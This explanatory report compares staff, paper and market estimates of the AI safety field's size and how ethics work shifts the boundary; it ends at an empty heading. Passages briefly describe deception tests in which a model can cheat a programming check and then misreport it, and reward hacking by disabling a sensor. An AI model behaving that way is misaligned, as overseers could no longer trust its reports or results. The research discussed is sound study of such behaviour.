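# Fairness, AI ethics and responsible-AI programs in estimates of the size of the AI safety field

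## What is counted, and what the terms mean

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field count the people working to make artificial intelligence safe, the research they publish, or the money that goes into the work. The published figures are hard to reconcile. One tally of staff at AI safety organisations in September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (an FTE is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same). *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. MarketsandMarkets' *Responsible AI Market* (2026), a commercial forecast, puts the market for "responsible AI" tools and services at $1.92 billion in 2025.

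The field looks about the size of a large secondary school in the staff tally, but the size of an industry in the market figure. The estimates differ partly because they count different things (people, articles and dollars) and partly because they cover different subjects. The staff tally is weighted towards organisations concerned with extreme outcomes from advanced AI, while the article count also includes research on biased algorithms, and the market figure includes software that banks buy to satisfy their regulators.

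### The kinds of work

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. People who connect it with AI are mostly thinking of future systems far more capable than present ones, pursuing goals their makers did not intend. These researchers use "alignment" to mean the work of getting a system to pursue what people want. A typical example is a test for deceptive behaviour. Researchers give a language model a programming task, leave open an easy way to cheat the automatic check, and afterwards ask the model how it reached its result. They then compare its account with the record of what it did. A false account does little harm in a programming exercise, but the same behaviour in a more capable system could conceal something serious.

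Bias, in the sense that concerns most of the public, means that a system treats some groups of people systematically worse than others. Fairness research tries to measure and reduce it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University, gives the example of a bank that audits its credit-scoring models by comparing approval and error rates across demographic groups, records what it finds, and corrects the models before using them. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* points out that in many AI papers "bias" is instead a technical term for a component of an algorithm. (CSET is the Georgetown research centre whose staff helped ETO define AI safety.) A search for "bias" will therefore turn up papers that have nothing to do with discrimination.

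Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason for a system's output. In Stanford HAI's example, a fraud-detection tool shows investigators which factors contributed most to each alert and gives the merchant a plain-language reason for flagging the transaction. Privacy work protects people's control over their personal data. Stanford HAI's example is a messaging app that encrypts conversations and shows users how to opt in or out of having their data used to train language models.

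Responsible AI is the label that companies and vendors use for policies, staff and tools meant to keep AI systems fair, explainable, private, secure and lawful. A platform might, for example, name one person who answers for its recommendation system, set thresholds for harm, and document who may approve a release. Compliance is the part of this work that a law or regulator requires. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before employers use them and every year afterward, and the results must be public. MarketsandMarkets describes a vendor, Holistic AI, that sells these audits to employers. Services that test, audit or certify AI systems for customers or regulators are also called AI assurance.

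Sources disagree about which of these labels includes the others. Stanford HAI lists safety as one of fourteen dimensions of responsible AI, alongside environmental sustainability and data stewardship. ETO instead defines AI safety to include bias and explainability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats responsible AI as the broad concept and AI ethics and AI safety as two bodies of research under it. A paper on discriminatory credit scores therefore counts as AI safety for some analysts and belongs under a separate heading for others, even though they agree on what it contains.

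### Two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety share vocabulary but have different origins. AI ethics, meaning research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use, took much of its institutional form from a series of workshops. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised one of them, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on 12 December 2014 at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Earlier that year a report to President Obama had warned that decisions informed by big data could discriminate even where nobody meant them to, and the organisers presented the workshop as an answer to the report's call for technical expertise. According to NeurIPS's abstract of the workshop, they asked how a classifier could stay accurate while shedding discriminatory bias, and how it could be powerful and still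 easy to interpret. They also asked, well before vendors sold compliance software, whether there were workable methods to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy.

The first full conference followed at New York University in February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. According to ACM FAccT (the conference's name since 2020), the organisers expected over 450 people, and the programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers. One prize-winning paper examined a model that was already affecting families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county used it in screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), began in the same year.

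*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to a different source, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a system much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic and that work on controlling it had to begin before such a system existed. Many AI researchers wanted no involvement in this. Introducing an interview in *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, Conn (2016) recalled four White House symposia that summer at which speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

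The paper that made the subject respectable in machine learning appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and in announcing the work Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Their subject was accidents: unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of a machine-learning system. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

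- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess should not switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should learn what counts as rubbish even though it can seldom stop to ask.
- Safe exploration: it may try out mopping strategies, but not with a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
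- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues say that they strongly support work on privacy, security and fairness, but they call accidents "another class of problem". Near the end, they list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", and remark that many of these topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them. The paper can therefore be cited for either excluding fairness from an AI safety count or including it. Neither passage is decisive, because both were meant to define the subject of one paper rather than to decide what a count should include.

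"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also fits awkwardly with a definition of safety based on existential risk. Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary, and often unhelpful, to invoke superintelligence when discussing accidents. They placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the two organisations most identified with existential risk from AI at the time, in a separate "Futurist Community", and hoped that their own work would help with both short-term and long-term risks. A strict count of work aimed at preventing human extinction might therefore leave out the best-known technical agenda in AI safety. The field's boundaries have also changed since 2016, when the paper listed transparency among the neighbouring topics. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is now one of the largest technical categories in the staff tally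 of 1,100.

The meaning of "safety" has broadened further since then. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, who also included monitoring and systemic effects. By 2024 Semafor was reporting that the definition had grown beyond existential risk to include bias, and that some in the field were annoyed by the change while others approved of it.

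The communities still differ mostly in how they diagnose a failure. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a social and technical system that reproduces old inequalities. Safety researchers see the difficulty of "alignment" as keeping a system under control, whereas ethics researchers ask whose values and interests its objective represents. The communities' institutions also differ, which directly affects counting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone. They could collect ethics papers from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, but for safety papers they had to extend an earlier dataset with work from a hand-picked list of laboratories and individual authors.

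### Unit, boundary and weight

Every estimate depends partly on its unit, which may be people, papers or dollars. A staff count describes one moment, ETO's count of 45,000 articles covers six years, and a market figure depends on what customers pay for. Dollar figures can measure either grants that fund work or the revenue vendors earn by selling it.

A narrow count includes only work aimed at existential or similarly extreme risks from AI, while a broad count also includes work on present harms such as bias, opacity and loss of privacy. Many actual definitions fall between the two or divide the work differently. ETO publishes its definition in unusual detail. It counts research as AI safety, roughly, if the main subject is making deployed systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects. ETO's analysts ordinarily include robustness, alignment, explainability and undesired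 bias, and leave out arguments about what fairness ought to mean and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. They call the definition "broad by design" and warn readers with longer-term concerns that the numbers may cover a different body of research from the one they have in mind. Broad definitions can also differ in which topics they include, since privacy, which ETO mostly excludes, is one of the core properties of responsible AI in Stanford HAI's framework.

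The relevance weight is the fraction of a person's or group's work that bears on the risk in question. Staff counts often need this weight because many people divide their time. Paper counts usually omit it. ETO, for example, includes an article if its main subject is AI safety and otherwise excludes it, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article doesn't count.

An invented organisation of 100 staff shows how much these choices matter. Ten people test language models for deceptive behaviour full time. Twenty engineers spend a quarter of their time helping with those tests and the rest on ordinary products. Thirty people work full time on fairness audits, explanation tools and privacy. The other forty handle sales, payroll and unrelated software. In one year, the testers publish 5 papers and the fairness and privacy staff publish 25. The organisation earns $6 million that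 year by selling audits, and it does not sell its deception tests.

A narrow count in FTE gives 10 plus a quarter of 20, or 15. Counting each contributor as a whole person instead gives 30. A broad count in FTE gives 45. Mistakenly counting the whole staff list gives 100. Changing the unit as well gives the following.

| Unit and weight | Narrow boundary | Broad boundary | Broad divided by narrow |
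|---|---|---|---|
| People, each contributor whole | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| People, in FTE | 15 | 45 | 3 |
| Papers in one year | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | $6 million | no ratio |

The organisation does the same work in every row, but including the ethics work increases the figure between twofold and sixfold, because the fairness staff in this example publish more per head and because partial effort is counted differently. The last row has no ratio because revenue excludes work that nobody buys. A market figure therefore has no narrow version for comparison unless somebody sells tests for extreme risks.

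The real figures have the same problem. Dividing 45,000 articles by 1,100 people gives about 41, but this ratio does not measure the size of the ethics field relative to the safety field, because it compares six years of output under a broad definition with one month's staff under a fairly narrow one. A useful comparison counts the same unit on both sides, such as people, papers or grants, and changes only the definition of the field. For each kind of evidence, the question is then how much of the gap comes from including ethics and corporate work, and how much comes from counting papers or dollars instead of people.

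## Counts of staff at AI safety organisations

Stephen McAleese calculated the figure of 1,100 people in a spreadsheet. He listed the organisations that work on AI safety, estimated the staff of each, discounted people who spend their time on something else, and added up the results. Nearly all of the judgement is in choosing which organisations to list and how much to discount their staff, and these two choices also determine whether ethics work is counted.

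McAleese had used the same method three years earlier in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which explained it more fully. That paper listed 21 technical groups and 12 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and governance, with an "other" row in each table for people outside them. Where possible, he counted an organisation's researchers from a web page that named them. Otherwise, he asked people who worked there, counted the people who had written its safety publications, or fell back on LinkedIn's staff numbers. He defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, and gave AI bias as an example of a short-term problem outside the definition.

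McAleese's estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI from many angles including ethics, shows how much the discount matters. He first entered 10 researchers, with a range from 5 to 70. A reader objected that the centre had at most a few people on AI safety, and McAleese cut the figure to 5. The reader then pointed out that the centre's own page on the subject listed five people, including one McAleese had already counted at another institute and another who did not seem to work on safety. McAleese looked again and found 21 research fellows, many of them with jobs elsewhere. Within three days of publishing the post, he had settled on 4, about a fifth of the fellows, with a range from 3 to 10.

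His two tables add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, or 363 in total, with a range from 140 to 761. He rounded the two counts to 300 and 100, giving a total of 400.

### The estimate of 400 for 80,000 Hours

A few months later, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also put the number of people working directly on reducing this risk at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. The figure is now out of date, but Hilton's account of it is still the clearest statement of what a narrow count of staff leaves out.

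Benjamin Hilton combined three estimates. For the first, he used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged how many of each organisation's staff worked directly on existential risk. For the second, he adapted a method by Gavin Leech, which includes a guess at the share of academic computer science relevant to the topic, and added a similar guess for other academic departments. The third was McAleese's list, with small changes to the categories.

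| Input | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 list, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 419 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is the cube root of their product. The bottom row shows this calculation, using his figures. A single high estimate affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average, which would be 458 for the three sums. He also assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, so the uncertainty is a factor by which the true number could be higher or lower, and his interval therefore extends much further above 400 than below it.

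The agreement between 347 and 348 is limited evidence that either figure is accurate, because both counts start from lists of much the same organisations. Leech's count tries to include academics wherever they work, and its technical figure is two to three times as high as the others. So even within a strictly narrow boundary, a count that looks beyond the well-known organisations may find about twice as many people.

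Hilton counted only time spent on potentially existential risks. He wrote that much of the wider work on AI safety and AI ethics aims at other risks but still seems relevant to existential ones. He called this work "indirect" and excluded it, though he admitted that it made the estimate difficult. He also excluded people still training for a career in the field and engineers who build systems that safety researchers happen to use.

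Hilton's count also excluded support staff. He estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, but his interval was very wide, from 2 to 2,357. He spent about two days on the whole exercise, after an earlier version that took three or four hours and gave an estimate of 300. He thought more work would not change any decision, since the field is small by either estimate.

### The 2025 tally

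McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed staff count available. He found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports, then visited their websites himself. He estimated each organisation's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The tally first posted in September 2025 was 620 FTE at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, for a total of 1,109.

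The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, the AI company Anthropic with 40, the model-testing group METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, appeared twice, with 10 and with 40. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30. The active technical total fell by 16, to 604, rather than by 20, because the first total was four short of the sum of its rows. McAleese also raised the non-technical total to 500, at 49 organisations, in the revised text, but the table beneath it still lists 45 organisations and 489 FTE. The two editions differ by 5 people overall. The calculations below use the first edition, whose non-technical total matches its table.

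McAleese did not repeat his 2022 definition, which excluded AI bias, in his 2025 post. One reader asked him to publish the guidelines he had used, and another asked whether the tally covered only misalignment. McAleese answered that the technical organisations worked on a variety of risks, including misuse. That description is still fairly narrow, and it fits most of the technical table but less of the non-technical one.

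### Ethics organisations inside the tally

Four of the 45 non-technical organisations belong at least as much to AI ethics as to AI safety. The table lists the Leverhulme Centre with 25 FTE, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a London body that studies the effects of data and AI on society) with 15, the AI Now Institute (a New York institute critical of the power of technology companies) with 15, and Stanford HAI with 5. Together they account for 60 of the 489 non-technical FTE, or 12%, and a little over 5% of the total for technical and non-technical organisations combined.

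A count of 25 makes the Leverhulme Centre the joint third-largest non-technical entry, with the policy side of the UK's AI Security Institute, behind the European AI Office and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2022 McAleese had put the centre's figure at 4. The centre may have grown since then, but 25 looks much more like its whole research staff than the few people left after the 2022 discount.

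A member of the Leverhulme Centre commented on the post that the centre's work covers a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of it bears specifically on governing "transformative" AI (systems powerful enough to change society as a whole). He had two groups in mind, one of which mostly evaluates AI systems and advises policymakers on the results. He expected the same to be true of other broad groups, such as Ada Lovelace. McAleese replied that he had guessed the safety fraction of each organisation, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the Leverhulme figure, but it is still 25 in the revised table.

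A quarter of 25 is about 6, close to the estimate of 4 from three years earlier. The commenter judged from inside the centre and the 2022 reader from its website, so one estimate probably didn't just repeat the other's error, though "maybe a quarter" is one person's impression. Nobody has offered a comparable fraction for AI Now or Stanford HAI.

The change of boundary also affects the field's apparent growth. McAleese's non-technical figure rose by 403, from 86 in 2022 to 489 in 2025. Ada Lovelace, AI Now and Stanford HAI all existed in 2022 but were missing from his earlier table. Their 35 FTE and the 21 he added at the Leverhulme Centre make up 56, or 14%, of the increase, and most of that probably reflects a more inclusive list rather than new people.

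These four are only the clearest cases. The European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry at 50, helps to enforce a law that covers discrimination and transparency as well as the most capable models, so anyone making a strict narrow count would have to decide how many of its officials to include. The ethics field is also far larger than 60 FTE. McAleese was not trying to list ethics organisations, so the few he included show how much ethics work entered a safety count but can't be used to estimate how large a broad count of staff would be.

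### People the tally misses

The opposite objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical safety group at Berkeley. He argued that McAleese's count of people at AI safety organisations was useful but didn't measure how many people work on AI safety, because many academics do technical safety research full time without using the label or belonging to a listed group. He granted that some staff of safety organisations work on other things, but expected the undercount to be the larger error. The table lists 10 FTE at CHAI, while he estimated about 18.

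He also said the list was missing several Chinese groups, including one that calls itself an AI safety institute, and a number of American "Responsible AI" initiatives, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought McAleese should possibly include the American initiatives, depending on McAleese's definition of AI safety.

The tally counts 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre and none at the Carnegie Mellon initiative, and no single definition of the field would produce both figures. A narrow count would probably leave out the Carnegie Mellon initiative and should also leave out most of the Leverhulme Centre, while a broad count should include both, along with a great many others.

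McAleese accepted the main point. He said he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field, which would miss a language-model researcher who splits the week evenly between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He considered adding an "other" category. His 2022 count already had one, made up of independent researchers, students and people in training programmes, who accounted for 80 of the 277 technical researchers. The 2025 table has separate rows for two individuals but no such category.

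Another reader used past revisions to estimate the undercount. McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50 in his 2022 count and above 100 in his 2025 count. The reader reasoned that if each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, the current one is probably also too low, by 50 to 100%. But part of the revision came from a change in method. In the older model, each organisation started at or near zero staff and grew steadily, whereas in the newer one each has its present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. McAleese pointed this out in his reply, while agreeing that he had also added organisations. The 50 to 100% is therefore better treated as an upper range than as a best guess.

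### Staff at the large laboratories

Safety staff at the large AI companies are the hardest to count, because the companies publish research but seldom say who works on what. McAleese looked at their safety agendas and publications and counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. This gave him 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff at each of the last two. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. McAleese conceded that his approach would miss staff who work on safety only some of the time, and that they could add up to a significant number.

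A Bloomberg column from March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gave a much higher figure. Olson wrote that the laboratories had refused to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to find them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up at most 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

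Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, the firm looked for anyone who might work on making AI safe for human use. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people are hard to describe as full-time staff. The work covered included aligning systems with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. A strict count of work on existential risk would exclude the last of these, which concerns a present harm to individuals. Olson gives no breakdown by task, so readers cannot subtract the people working on present harms from the total.

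OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing, and xAI did not reply. The companies have an interest in a high number, and their objections are weak evidence without figures. But Olson also says that the search probably missed relevant staff, since public profiles give only a rough picture. The count could well overstate the number of staff working on existential risk while understating the number working on safety of every kind.

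### The total under each correction

The table below applies the corrections to McAleese's 1,109 one at a time, each starting again from the original total.

| Correction | FTE | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tally as first posted | 1,109 | |
| Leverhulme Centre at a quarter | 1,090 | −2% |
| All four ethics organisations at a quarter | 1,064 | −4% |
| All four ethics organisations removed | 1,049 | −5% |
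| CHAI at 18 instead of 10 | 1,117 | +1% |
| The 80 "other" technical researchers of 2022 added | 1,189 | +7% |
| Ten responsible-AI centres of 15 FTE each added (invented figure) | 1,259 | +14% |
| Glass.ai's 373 in place of the rows for the same laboratories | 1,377 | +24% |
| Technical total raised by 50% | 1,419 | +28% |
| Technical total doubled | 1,729 | +56% |

Some of these rows are more reliable than others. The ethics rows are based on a fraction that one insider suggested for one centre. The 80 "other" researchers may since have joined organisations on the list, and their number may also have grown. Nobody has counted the responsible-AI centres, so their row only gives a sense of scale. Every ten centres the size of Ada Lovelace's entry would add 150 staff. The Glass.ai row replaces McAleese's count of 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with 373. It mixes dates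 six months apart, and it broadens who is counted as well as correcting the staff numbers. The upward corrections cannot simply be added together, because a doubled technical total would already include many of the missing laboratory staff.

Removing every ethics organisation from McAleese's count of 1,100 would lower it by 60, while plausible corrections for missing safety researchers would raise it by hundreds. For staff lists of this kind, the uncertainty about who does safety work in universities and companies is therefore larger than the effect of including ethics organisations.

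### "A few thousand"

No full recount, organisation by organisation, seems to have appeared in 2026, and people who study hiring in the field were still asking for one that spring. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an 80,000 Hours article dated 24 February, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) cites the 2025 total of 1,100 and suggests that it may be an undercount. She estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks).

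The article's reason is that the 1,100 includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on "AI safety". This is not quite right, since the tally includes AI Now, Ada Lovelace and the Leverhulme Centre, none of which brands itself as a safety organisation. The underlying complaint, which the CHAI researcher had also made, is sound, but the article offers no calculation to support a few thousand. None of the corrections above reaches 2,000 on its own, and doubling the technical total and adding the ten invented centres would give 1,879. A few thousand is possible if universities and companies employ many more full-time safety researchers than anyone has listed, but for now it is a judgement about the size of an undercount, whereas readers could check the calculation behind Hilton's 400.

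Hilton counted people working directly on existential risk, while Qureshi's phrase, "the most important risks raised by AGI", could include work that Hilton would have called indirect. The increase from 400 to a few thousand in three years therefore reflects real growth, a larger allowance for people nobody has listed, and perhaps a broader definition of the field.

Counting support staff could close some of the gap between the estimates without changing which subjects are included. Qureshi argues that AI risks are neglected by comparing the estimate of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation. Those employees include fundraisers and accountants as well as conservationists. Hilton's total for the start of 2023 would similarly have been about 1,200 if it had included the people in complementary roles, whose number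 he put, very uncertainly, at 800.

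## Counts of research papers and their authors

Staff lists miss professors who work on AI safety without joining a safety organisation, which is the main weakness of the 1,100 tally. Counts of papers avoid this problem because those professors' papers are public. Paper counts also allow a cleaner test of what ethics work adds, since anyone can label each paper in a fixed set as safety or ethics and see how the total changes. Roytburg and Miller have done this on a large scale. ETO's count of papers, the best known, has one broad category, so readers cannot remove the ethics papers.

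### How ETO decides what counts

ETO's definition of AI safety is based on whether deployed systems do their intended job without much harm, and it does not mention discrimination. It still covers bias because the analysts, who often have to guess what a system's makers intended, assume that nobody intends something a reasonable outsider would condemn. The designers of a credit-scoring algorithm presumably do not mean it to discriminate illegally by race, just as the makers of an autonomous car do not mean it to kill people. Under the definition, illegal discrimination is therefore a malfunction, and a paper on reducing it counts as a safety paper.

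A paper on making a system satisfy a specific definition of fairness ordinarily counts, but arguments about what fairness ought to mean do not. In ETO's example, an article arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals probably wouldn't count, but an article on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would. The rules of thumb also exclude most privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as research on producing training data responsibly, unless that research affects how the system behaves.

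These exclusions remove a good part of AI ethics, but others remove work on existential risk. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government would not qualify. Policy research is less likely to count, and research agendas ordinarily do not. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that made the subject respectable, is a research agenda for most of its length, so on a literal reading it would fall outside ETO's definition. The definition therefore includes most of the engineering from both fields and leaves out much of their philosophy and politics, rather than just adding ethics to a narrow definition of safety.

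ETO found no authoritative journal or accepted standard from which to take a definition of AI safety for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends. It chose a broad definition to capture a wide variety of plausible views of AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* also reports that the Georgetown researchers chose a broad definition rather than counting existential risks alone. This makes sense for a dashboard with many kinds of users, but the published totals do not separate bias or explainability from other topics, so readers cannot tell how much either one adds.

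### How the classifier works

Nobody can read every AI article, so ETO trained a model to imitate its staff's judgments about which ones are relevant to AI safety. ETO's *Documentation* for its database of over 280 million scholarly articles describes the procedure. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Other researchers at CSET, working from the same written definition, independently marked 256 of those articles, and the two readers agreed on 75% of them.

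The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on particular words, venues or publication dates. Each rule assigned a rough label to the articles it applied to. Software combined these into provisional labels, including labels for thousands of articles nobody had read, and the team trained a classifier on the result. The classifier then sorted the English-language AI articles in the database into safety and everything else.

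ETO's human readers agreed with 73.1% of the classifier's safety labels (its precision), and the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that the readers labeled as safety (its recall). If both rates held for all articles, the two kinds of error would partly cancel out, and the 45,000 articles would correspond to about 41,000 real ones (45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798).

The reported scores may not hold for AI articles in general. The articles that staff marked came partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, and the scores imply that roughly 30% of the test articles were about safety, compared with 2 or 3% of all AI articles. When safety articles are that rare, even a low rate of false alarms adds many unrelated articles to the count. The true number under this definition could therefore be well below 41,000.

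### ETO's totals

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first total, about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The next edition gave 45,000. The current edition covers 2019 to 2024 and breaks the articles down by country. American organisations had authors on 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world's, so the world total must be about 56,000. For all AI research, ETO counts 459,932 Chinese articles and gives China's share as 25%, which makes the world total about 1.84 million.

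| Years covered | AI safety articles | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% |
| 2018 to 2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| 2019 to 2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | about 3% (calculated) |

The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. Growth does not explain all the differences between them. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the current edition uses more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. In the previous edition, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The current edition has fewer, 11,829, even though annual American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so most of the drop probably comes from the new affiliation data.

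The 3% share also depends on which countries' research the database covers. Safety makes up about 4.5% of the American AI articles and 1.5% of the Chinese ones, and the database omits articles published only in Chinese. Including them would probably lower the worldwide share.

The list of companies gives some idea of what the definition covers. IBM has 241 safety articles and Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm best known for car parts, has 93, ahead of Nvidia with 83. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in ETO's top ten. Bosch is hardly an AI safety organisation by the standard of McAleese's tally, but its sensors have to recognise pedestrians in the rain, so it has good reason to study whether AI works outside the laboratory. In its first edition, ETO named algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the notable clusters of safety research, along with data poisoning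 and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It did not say what fraction of the total they made up.

### The 2026 conference tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post with a public dataset, counts ethics and fairness separately from AI safety. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class has 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

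| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% is large enough that it would remain even if many papers were misclassified. Some of it may still come from the safety class's emphasis on advanced systems. A 2020 paper on fooling an image classifier would fit the class less well than a 2025 paper on fooling a chatbot, even if the methods were similar.

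The safety class also covers more than work strictly on existential risk. Interpretability is the largest topic with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, robustness against deliberately misleading inputs with 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) with 286. Scheming and deception has 34 papers, and methods for controlling a model that may be working against its users have 9. The makers considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but decided against it because they found that language models judged it poorly and human judges could contradict one another.

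The post gives a total only for the safety class (2,328). Adding fairness and explainability requires counting those classes in the underlying data, which the makers have released. Roytburg and Miller's figures for the same conferences, discussed below, are a rough substitute.

The tracker does provide evidence on the undercount in staff lists. Its makers checked about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found links in about 600 of them. For 2026, they found links in 150 of 954 papers. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would change these results only slightly. Most people who write safety papers for these conferences seem to work outside the organisations that a tally like McAleese's would list, as the CHAI researcher argued.

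Conference papers are only part of the literature. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another post from 2026, describes a database that includes preprints (papers put online before or without peer review). Its compiler started with about 350 known safety papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the ones it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database has close to 4,000 papers, compared with 2,319 at the three conferences since 2020. This method would miss safety work, however relevant, from a community that does not cite the first 350 papers.

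### Dividing one total by the other

For 2019 to 2024, ETO's data imply about 56,000 safety articles, almost a hundred times the 585 in the conference tracker. ETO uses a broader definition, but its classifier also searched far more papers, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone.

| 2019 to 2024 | ETO | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
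| AI papers searched | about 1,840,000 | 31,566 | 58 |
| Share on safety | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| Safety papers | about 56,000 | 585 | 96 |

The factor of 96 is the product of 58 and 1.6, so nearly all of it comes from differences in coverage. Even the 1.6 does not measure the effect of including ethics, because papers at three selective conferences differ from AI research in general in many ways besides the share about fairness. The two totals describe different bodies of work, so their ratio has no useful meaning.

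### Safety and ethics papers at the same conferences

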